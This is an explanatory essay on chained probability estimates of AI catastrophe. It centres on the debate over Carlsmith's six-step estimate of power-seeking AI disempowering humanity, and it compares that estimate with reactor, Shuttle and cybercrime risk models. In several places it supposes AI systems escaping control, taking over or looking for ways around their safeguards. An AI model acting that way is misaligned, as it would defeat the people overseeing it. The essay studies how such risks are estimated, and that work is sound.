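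People may know the rule and still make the error. Yudkowsky suspects that imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through one does. He most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's chain estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier ones. But he agreed that it is very hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has absorbed several surprises in a row, and he counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

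Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares argued that if the first couple of surprising steps on someone's list come true, the process that produced the list was probably getting something right, so the later steps deserve much more confidence. Carlsmith agreed in general, and suggested that very fast AI progress or general incompetence in society's response might be a shared cause linking the steps. He was also considering raising his 40% for step 5, because in a world where AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, they may well be able to go on to take over. But he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well people respond to it, and when steps have no common cause, seeing the earlier ones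 happen gives little reason to change the probabilities of the later ones.

To fix this, he makes a suspected shared cause a separate premise. For Trump, that would mean estimating how likely he was to be a very effective campaigner, and then his chances if he was and if he wasn't. In the two-world example, the assessor would put 50% on the dangerous world, multiply the probabilities of the steps within each world, and add the two results, weighted by how likely each world is. She would get 50% without imagining any surprises.

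The people who reviewed Carlsmith's report do seem to have based their answers on general outlooks. About a dozen of them gave their own probabilities for his six steps. In thirteen of the fifteen pairs of steps, reviewers who gave a higher probability for one step tended to give a higher probability for the other. If the direction of each correlation were a coin toss, the chance of thirteen or more positive ones would be 0.4%. The blogger who calculated this told readers to put almost no trust in it, because the fifteen correlations are not independent. He had also dropped one reviewer, filled in missing figures for Soares, and wondered whether he would have published the result if it had contradicted his view.

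A correlation between people does not show that any of them made a mistake, since a consistent pessimist may have conditioned each answer correctly on the earlier steps. The correlation still matters to a reader who can't tell whom to believe, because averaging the reviewers' answers step by step lowers the total, as mixing answers did in Bates's simulation. Ben Garfinkel's six figures multiply to 0.4% and Daniel Kokotajlo's to 44%. Those two totals average 22%, but averaging the two reviewers' figures at each step and then multiplying gives only 7.7%. A reader who settles for 7.7% overlooks that if the first five steps did happen, she would by then believe Kokotajlo almost completely.

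### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith agrees that his estimate leaves out other routes to catastrophe, which is why he calls it a lower bound. The dispute is over how much risk those routes add. He told Soares he doubted that scenarios in which one of his premises fails make up close to half of the risk, because almost any scenario for this kind of catastrophe includes an AI system that can plan, a great deal of damage and a loss of human control. If the omitted scenarios make up no more than half of the risk, including them would at most double his 5% estimate.

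In a comment quoted in *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky called Carlsmith's 5% estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy and mocked it for allowing only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Other commenters pointed out that step 2 is actually about strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems, and he accepted the correction. Raising that step from 80% to 100% would only increase Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

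Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, thought its framing led readers to overlook routes to catastrophe even within the six steps. He observed that good players of strategy board games look for positions from which they are confident of winning. The equivalent for AI would be a stable state in which nobody anywhere releases a system that disempowers humanity. A reader asked instead for the probability of catastrophe can easily picture just one system and one developer. Suppose that twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that escapes control. Someone who pictures a typical developer thinks of 5%, but the chance that at least one of the twenty releases such a system is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Carlsmith replied that a good outcome is too broad a target, because it also requires that people don't misuse AI systems that work as intended, but he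 agreed that the report could have said more about the need for a state in which no one deploys a dangerous system.

Soares took the reframing further by writing a chain for survival. Humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to sound moderate could give these 50%, 75% and 60% (Soares's illustrative figures), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of surviving. Moderate probabilities therefore produce a low risk estimate if catastrophe needs everything to go wrong, and a high one if survival needs everything to go right. Carlsmith objected that survival does not strictly need all three conditions. People might get through with less than twenty years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Both Soares's chain for survival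 and Carlsmith's chain for catastrophe leave out some routes to those outcomes.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many alternative routes to an event can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many requirements can shrink it. If an event has ten independent routes with a 2% chance each, its probability is 18%. An assessor who finds 2% uncomfortably extreme and writes 7% for each route gets 52%.

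### Numbers near the middle

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities lowers the final estimate more as the number of steps grows. Suppose the right answer for some event is 90%, and an assessor splits it into 24 equally likely steps. She must give each step 99.6% to get 90% overall. If she gives each step 95%, which already sounds very confident, she gets 29%.

Soares suspected that this explained most of Carlsmith's result. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of around 50%, so *n* steps multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

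Carlsmith had tried to guard against this. The appendix to his report that leaves out the step about incentives also combines the last three steps into one, which he gives 20%. With 65% for building the systems and 35% for alignment, the three premises multiply to 4.6%, about the same as before. If the number of steps had been determining the answer, halving it should have raised the total a good deal. But Carlsmith already knew the longer version's result and was trying to keep his figures consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence. He also doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias.

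Soares ran a better test on himself, although he also knew what he was looking for. He gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six steps would produce a lower figure, quickly wrote down six answers, and got 69%. The extra steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was on his guard. The effect is real, but small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%.

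People also make this criticism of optimists. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticizes a five-stage argument for low risk, noting that even 90% at every stage multiplies to only 59%. But if 90% is the right conditional probability at all five stages, then 59% is the right answer, so a critic has to show which of the five figures is too low.

### The same six steps in other hands

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's report. They were generalists it had picked for their accuracy in earlier, mostly short-range tournaments. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, paid for the work. The superforecasters first answered alone, then argued with one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential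 risk?"*.

| Step | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 80% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 58% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 5% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
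| Product of the steps | 0.2% | 5.1% | 30% | 69% |
| Overall estimate | 1% | 5% | 30% | over 77% |

Everyone in the table used the same six steps, but the products run from 0.2% to 69%, so the number of steps can't explain the spread. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the last three, so they seem to expect dangerous systems that people can contain.

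The forecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median answers to the six questions. The gap could mean that splitting the problem into steps lowered their answers, and Good Judgment's survey asked them directly whether multiplying gave a different figure from their overall judgement. But the gap could also come from multiplying medians. The person with the median answer may differ from one question to the next, so the 0.2% need not match anybody's forecast. If the more worried forecasters were worried at several steps, the median of everyone's totals can easily be higher than the product of the medians.

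The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. That question allows an extra 130 years, assumes the technology will exist and does not require Carlsmith's particular steps, so the gap between 6% and 1% does not measure the fallacy either. Carlsmith changed his view only slightly. He did not find the written arguments persuasive, and he thought the last step, on which he and the superforecasters differed by 55 percentage points, was largely a matter of ethics.

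### What people miss in an undivided story

Instead of multiplying the probabilities of each step, we could estimate the probability of the whole sequence directly, but psychologists have found that people judge this badly too. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most chose the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet is only 48% (0.9⁷). They seem to have started from 90% and not adjusted down far enough, an error that multiplying would have corrected.

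Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's probability was more than three times the first group's, even though the longer story can't come true unless the shorter one does. Vivid accounts of AI takeover may affect readers in a similar way, and someone who gives a single figure for the whole story can do so without examining its weakest part.

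Other experiments split an event into alternatives instead of successive steps, which psychologists call unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out some of the main branches, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have to account for the missing causes.

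These results support both sides. The car experiment supports Yudkowsky's charge about missing routes, because people who work from a list give too little weight to what isn't on it. But unpacking can also lower a chain estimate if an analyst lists many ways for each step to fail. This happened to Kaufman when he first estimated the chance that cryonics would work. He included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had to revise the estimate.

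None of these experiments involved an unprecedented catastrophe, and they don't show whether the 23.2% that Bates's respondents gave directly was more accurate than the figure from their steps. Kaufman's best evidence for splitting comes from business, where companies estimate what fraction of website visitors will become customers by multiplying the fractions who get through each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can count the visitors who get through each stage, and nobody can do that for Carlsmith's steps.

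Carlsmith points out that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. In his discussion with Soares, he imagined a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so it would be absurd not to multiply their probabilities. A good chain has one step for each separate requirement of the argument. If a direct estimate and a chain disagree, the assessor can look for the step that accounts for the difference and check whether she believes the probability she gave it.

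### When the whole argument might be wrong

Very small answers call for an extra correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the disaster, A for a sound argument and ¬A for an unsound one, the full probability is:

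P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a chain of steps gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the chain is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility that the chain is right contributes just under one in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is wrong contributes 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. The total is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the chain's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the chain's estimate would hardly change the total.

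A 1% chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of their papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium reacted in a way their model had left out.

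Longer chains leave more room for such errors. Before physicists began colliding heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a safety analysis put the chance of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After they corrected the argument, the estimated risk was still tiny.

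Under this formula, the total can never be less than P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A), which sets a floor under very small answers. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad, estimated the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's original 5%, the total is at least one in 2,000. Thorstad could reply that his figures already include this doubt, so adding it again would count it twice. But he gave two of the steps probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%, which leave very little room for doubt.

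Allowing for error in a chain that gives 5% can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's six steps badly misdescribe the problem. If the risk in that case would be 30%, his total rises from 5.1% to 10.1%. If it would be 1%, because AI systems turn out not to seek power and only a few unusual routes to catastrophe remain, his total falls to 4.3%. Ord and colleagues similarly note that allowing for error lowers probabilities near 100%.

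## How do risk analysts put uncertainty around a chain of probabilities?

Carlsmith got his range of roughly 1% to 40% by setting all six of his probabilities low, then all of them high. Engineers who assess reactors and spacecraft have more systematic ways to put a range around a chain of probabilities, and some of their estimates are old enough to compare with the accidents that followed.

### Event trees and fault trees

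A hypothetical hospital loses mains power once every two years. Two backup generators should then start, and if neither does, batteries run the intensive-care unit while someone restores the supply. Each generator fails to start one time in 50 because of a fault in that generator alone, such as a worn starter motor. Both draw fuel from the same tank, and one time in 500 the fuel is contaminated and neither will run. The batteries run out before the supply is restored one time in ten.

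An analyst drawing an event tree begins with the power cut and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. Multiplying along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence of events. For a fault tree, the analyst starts from a failure and works back to its causes, joining them with an AND gate if all of them must occur and an OR gate if one is enough. Losing the backup supply requires both generators to fail separately, or the fuel to be bad:

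1/50 × 1/50 + 1/500 = 0.04% + 0.2% = 0.24%

The sum ignores a tiny overlap. The event tree then gives 0.5 × 0.24% × 10% = 0.012% a year, or one blackout in about 8,300 years. An analyst who forgot about the shared tank would get one blackout in 50,000 years.

Carlsmith's estimate covers a single branch of an event tree, the one on which every safeguard fails. His six steps have no fault trees beneath them, so he judged each probability directly.

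### From a number to a family of curves

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as a list of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards produces a risk curve, which gives the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing the curve to probability times damage, because a remote chance of a disaster can then look the same as a high chance of a mishap.

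Whenever analysts presented a risk curve, someone would ask how confident they were in it. To address this, Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which is how often something would happen over many trials, from probability, which they used to mean a degree of belief. An analyst who is unsure of a frequency can spread belief over its possible values, which they called "probability of frequency". A probability distribution over the possible values of a probability is more generally called a second-order distribution.

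Suppose the hospital's engineer thinks that this model of generator fails either one time in 100 or three times in 100, and finds the two equally likely. Her credence that a generator will fail next time is the mean, 2%. In symbols, with φ for the frequency and p(φ) for her distribution over it:

P(failure next time) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

The 2% she calculates from the distribution isn't enough to recover it, because an engineer who was sure of the frequency could give the same figure. If she gives a distribution for every level of damage, she gets a family of risk curves. For example, she is 90% confident that the true frequency at any given level of damage is no higher than the 90% curve shows.

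An event that can happen only once has no actual frequency, so Kaplan and Garrick imagined people taking the same course of action many times. This is easy to picture for a reactor, where the plant stays the same while the weather, pumps and operators differ. For advanced AI, somebody has to decide what stays fixed between repetitions, which Bates also left open when discussing low-risk worlds. The distribution over the frequency is very wide if the difficulty of alignment is the same every time and narrow if it varies, although the mean can be the same in both cases.

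To carry these distributions through a tree, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation, the random-drawing method that Sandberg and Bates used. *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (Kaplan, 1981) describes the principle of replacing each number with a distribution and each arithmetical operation with the matching operation on distributions. A shortcut works when all the probabilities are small. Suppose an analyst trusts each of *n* probabilities to within a factor of *k*, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The product is then good to within a factor of *k* to the power √*n* if the errors are independent, and *k* to the power *n* if they all have the same cause. With six probabilities, each good to within a factor of 3, the product is good to within a factor of 15 if the errors are independent and 729 if they share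 a cause. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore publish a range that is far too narrow.

Few decisions need the most sophisticated analysis of uncertainty. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguished six levels of sophistication and discussed when the most expensive one is justified.

| Level | What the analyst reports | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|
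| 0 | A hazard exists | Intensive care could lose all power |
| 1 | The worst case | Power stays off until every patient on a ventilator dies |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The longest credible blackout is six hours |
| 3 | A best estimate | A typical blackout lasts ten minutes |
| 4 | One risk curve | The yearly chance of a blackout longer than a minute, an hour and so on |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | Several such curves, each with a stated level of confidence |

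At level 5 the analyst separates chance variation from ignorance. This matters in practice because further study can reduce only the ignorance, as Abrahamsson explained in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2002). A bare warning that AI could kill everyone belongs at level 0 or 1. Carlsmith's 5% is one point on a level 4 curve, and his range is a rough attempt at level 5.

### The Reactor Safety Study

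Event trees and fault trees were first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study for the American nuclear regulator. Too few reactors had run for long enough to show how often serious accidents happen, so his team calculated the probabilities of many chains of component failures and added them up. Earlier estimates had differed widely, and some officials were nervous. One of them, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" (American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

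Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They put the chance of an accident with many deaths far lower, because they expected most meltdowns to harm few people or none.

Critics attacked the data, the calculations and the comparisons with other risks, and in July 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were in general greatly understated. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had commended the method.

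The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The campaign group WISE International quotes a statement in which the Commission also said it no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable. The study's defenders partly agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen had thought, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compares the study's predictions with operating experience, notes that an Electric Power Research Institute report conceded only that the bounds were perhaps understated, and not necessarily by much.

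In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, so the study was a useful guide to the sources of danger, whether or not its overall risk estimates were sound.

Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of meltdowns in that time is 0.7, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. This is only a rough test, because the study covered American plants and Chernobyl's design was very different. In the United States, Three Mile Island is the only meltdown at a large commercial plant in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the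 study's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years is 18%, so the American record is consistent with the estimate.

Fukushima is harder to set aside. Its reactors were similar in design to those at Peach Bottom, an American plant that Rasmussen's team analysed in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016). One tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors, and three cores melted. Like the hospital's fuel tank, the tsunami was a single cause that defeated safeguards meant to back one another up.

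### The Space Shuttle

Reactor accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell from the record whether an estimate is good or several times too low. The Space Shuttle flew and failed often enough to provide a clearer test. Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100.

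If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. It flew 135 missions and lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is less than one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers'. Even if the managers had added a range reaching a hundred times higher, to one in 1,000, its upper end would have been far below the observed rate of one in 68.

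Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA's analysts used full probabilistic models to reconstruct how the risk had changed over time. They put it at about one in ten for the earliest flights and about one in 90 for the last. The early figure includes dangers that engineers only later recognised as serious, such as foam breaking off the fuel tank. Nobody in 1981 could have reached that figure by widening the ranges on the dangers they already took seriously.

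### Writing down what the steps share

Analysts can record shared causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event or quantity and arrows run from causes to the things they directly affect. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. For the hospital, the analyst draws arrows from the fuel to both generators.

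With the fuel included, the chance that the first generator fails is 0.2% + 99.8% × 2%, or 2.2%. If it fails, the chance that the fuel is bad rises from 0.2% to 9.1%, and the chance that the second fails rises from 2.2% to 10.9%. The chance that both fail is 2.2% × 10.9% = 0.24%, the same as in the fault tree. Someone who multiplied 2.2% by 2.2% would get 0.05%, a fifth of the right answer.

Describing every combination of six steps that either happen or don't takes 63 separate probabilities. Multiplying six unconditional probabilities takes only six, but the result is right only if the steps are independent. A network in which one hidden cause influences all six steps takes thirteen: one for the cause, and two for each step, with the cause present and absent. Analysts can then calculate the probability that all six steps happen as in the two-world example, by multiplying the step probabilities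 within each case, weighting each product by the probability of that case, and adding the results.

Networks also have drawbacks. An analyst has to fill in a table of 1,024 rows for a node with ten yes-or-no causes. The arrows can't form a loop, even though an AI accident might lead to regulation that changes the chance of the next accident. An analyst can represent this feedback by drawing separate nodes for each year, but then has to guess many more numbers. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and that modelling the links can introduce new quantities so uncertain that the modelling doesn't help.

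### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complained in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook the dependence between events. Several of the same researchers then tried to improve on this in cybersecurity, where some historical data exists. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine Bayesian networks, each for one type of attacker, target and attack. Each network estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. An attacker must complete every stage to succeed, so the chance of success is itself a chain of conditional probabilities.

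The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change as attackers' AI systems became more skilled, measuring skill by the hardest task a system could complete on two public security tests. No data connect test scores with real crime, so they had to ask people for these estimates.

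For one of the nine scenarios, the researchers recruited nine of the 43 security specialists they approached. Each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The specialists discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and then estimated again. Because this process takes weeks or months, with about 50 estimates per person, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

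In each round of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer drew all the values from one expert's answers. This avoids mixing experts' opinions, which distorted Bates's simulation. The assumed skill of the AI system also links the stages of an attack, since a more skilled system helps with many of them. Jackson and colleagues still consider dependence a weak point of AI risk models in general. Most assume that their parameters are independent, which the researchers say is rarely justified.

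In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss, and a system able to complete every task on the tests raised it further. In almost every scenario, the distributions also widened as the assumed AI became more capable. The human specialists were less sure about systems that did not yet exist, and gave more weight to extreme losses. Murray and colleagues then checked how much each of the four factors contributed to the spread, and found that no single factor explained it. Even a perfect study of how often attacks succeed, for example, would leave much of the uncertainty about losses.

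Oddly, AI assistance lowered the expected loss in two scenarios. The simulated experts had sometimes argued that clumsy tools would slow down skilled attackers. But they had also given narrower, more symmetrical ranges than in the no-AI estimates, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from how the experts expressed their uncertainty.

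In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied through the model, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published them so that experts can find the specific number they disagree about, as Carlsmith and his reviewers could with his six steps.

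### Bands instead of points

Some analysts think even a carefully elicited distribution claims too much precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors trace paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm in society, then place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity. Each band covers roughly an order of magnitude. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the bands into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that point probabilities suit risks with a statistical record, which new kinds of AI failure lack.

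Probability bands one order of magnitude wide work better for a whole scenario than for the steps of a chain. All six of Carlsmith's probabilities fall between 10% and 100%, and an assessor who knew only that could say only that their product lies between one in a million and 100%. Such bands are informative about a rare event, where the question may be whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. But they can't distinguish 40% from 80%, and most of the argument about Carlsmith's estimate concerns differences of that size.

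### When the chain has to hold

An engineering safety case resembles Soares's chain for survival, in which everything has to go right. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and it typically fails if any essential part fails. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small, seven-component fragment of an argument that an AI system would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component.

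Risk analysts have used two methods to work out how confident they must be in each of seven parts to be 95% confident in the conclusion. The first treats the parts as independent and multiplies the confidence in each, so each part needs about 99.3% confidence, the seventh root of 0.95. The second adds up the doubts. A 95% conclusion allows 5% doubt in total, or about 0.7% for each part. Adding doubts is more cautious because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the parts are related.

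The two methods differ more when the parts are weaker. With 95% confidence in each of the seven components, multiplying gives 70% and adding doubts gives 65%. If all seven doubts were the same doubt, the right answer would be 95%. A complete safety case has many more components than this fragment, and with 50 independent parts, each would need 99.9% confidence to give about 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such levels when the parts include judgements about the future. They note that a different structure might help, such as several separate arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are faulty is 1%.

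### Missing steps and shared errors

All of these methods vary the numbers in an existing tree, so even a wide second-order distribution covers only the branches on that tree. Leaving out a route to catastrophe makes the total too low, as Carlsmith said of his own estimate, but leaving out a condition that catastrophe requires, such as the failure of a safeguard the analyst didn't know about, makes it too high. Jackson and colleagues report a concern among the 22 experts at the workshop behind their paper that many current AI risk models are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. Such models can help compare safety measures, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

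Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and estimating its frequency like that of any listed scenario. They argued that there is always some evidence about this category, since a scenario that had already happened would be on the list. Suppose an analyst first treats every yearly frequency between 0% and 100% as equally likely, and then sees 1,000 reactor-years without an unlisted scenario. By Bayes' theorem, her probability of one in the next reactor-year is 1/1,002.

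For AI systems more capable than any yet built, there are no years of experience to count, so the same calculation gives 1/2, which is just the starting assumption. Experience with weaker systems helps to the extent that stronger ones will behave the same way, which is disputed. Unlike a pump, an AI system may also look for ways around its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling advanced AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and so fail in ways nobody had listed.

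The other gap is error that the experts share. Suppose nine experts estimate the same probability. Each has an independent error, typically a factor of 3, and all of them are also off by another factor of 3 in the same direction because they read the same misleading study. Averaging their answers on a logarithmic scale shrinks the independent error to a factor of about 1.4 but does not reduce the shared error. An analyst who looks only at how much the experts disagree will therefore report a range of about a factor of 1.4 either way, when the average is typically off by a factor of about 3. Asking 900 experts instead of nine would narrow the reported range but barely improve the estimate.

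Outcomes could expose such an error, as they did with the managers' figure for the Shuttle. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate a model of AI catastrophe this way without suffering the event it is meant to help prevent. They suggest partial checks, such as testing how much the result changes when one input changes, or comparing several models built on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of a loss but the same ranking of safety measures, Jackson and colleagues think the ranking deserves some trust. But models built by different teams can still rely on the same experts or test scores. This problem is worse with simulated experts played by one language model, because they all draw on the same training data. In the cybercrime project, the simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the human specialists did, perhaps only because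 they shared more mistakes.

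## What can be used when no single distribution is credible?

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a distribution for every uncertain quantity, even when the analyst has no good reason to prefer one to another. Suppose she knows only that a project will take between 10 and 50 years. If she treats every duration in that range as equally likely, the project has a 25% chance of finishing within 20 years. A colleague could express the same range as a speed, with the team completing between 2% and 10% of the work each year. If he treats every speed as equally likely, the chance of finishing within 20 years is 62.5%, even though he has the same information as she does.

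An analyst who does not want the choice of distribution to determine the answer can report less than a full distribution. The conclusion is then less definite, and it can be hard to know how to use it.

### Bounds on a probability

The simplest option is an interval probability, in which the assessor gives a lower and an upper limit on the chance of an event but does not say which values between them are more likely. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. She thinks inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses of a coin, and no more likely than heads in a single toss.

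We can also read the limits as betting prices. She would buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens for up to $25, and sell it for $50 or more. At prices in between, she may do neither. Someone with a single credence of 40% has no such gap, because they would buy below $40 and sell above it.

If an assessor puts each conditional probability in a six-step chain between 30% and 80%, the overall probability lies between 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, and 0.8⁶, or 26%. Each conditional probability varies by less than a factor of three, but the overall probability varies by a factor of 360. These limits hold however the steps depend on one another, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

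An assessor who knows only how likely each step is on its own has a harder problem. For two events, the chance of both lies between these limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The probability that all *n* events happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest of the probabilities. With six events at 60% each, the sum is 3.6, and subtracting 5 gives a negative number, so the chance that all six happen can be anything from 0 to 60%.

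The chance that all six events happen can be zero even if each is 60% likely. With ten equally likely futures, the first event could fail in futures 1 to 4, the second in 5 to 8, and the third in 9, 10, 1 and 2, so at least one event would fail in every future. The chance is 60% if all six events happen in the same six futures, and 4.7% if they are independent, as it was for the burglar facing locks from six makers.

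Even a little knowledge of how the steps are linked narrows the range. If she is sure that the earlier steps never make the next one less likely, the lower limit rises from 0 to 4.7%. The limits are also much closer together when every event is very likely, as in the seven-part safety case.

### Probability boxes, evidence theory and credal sets

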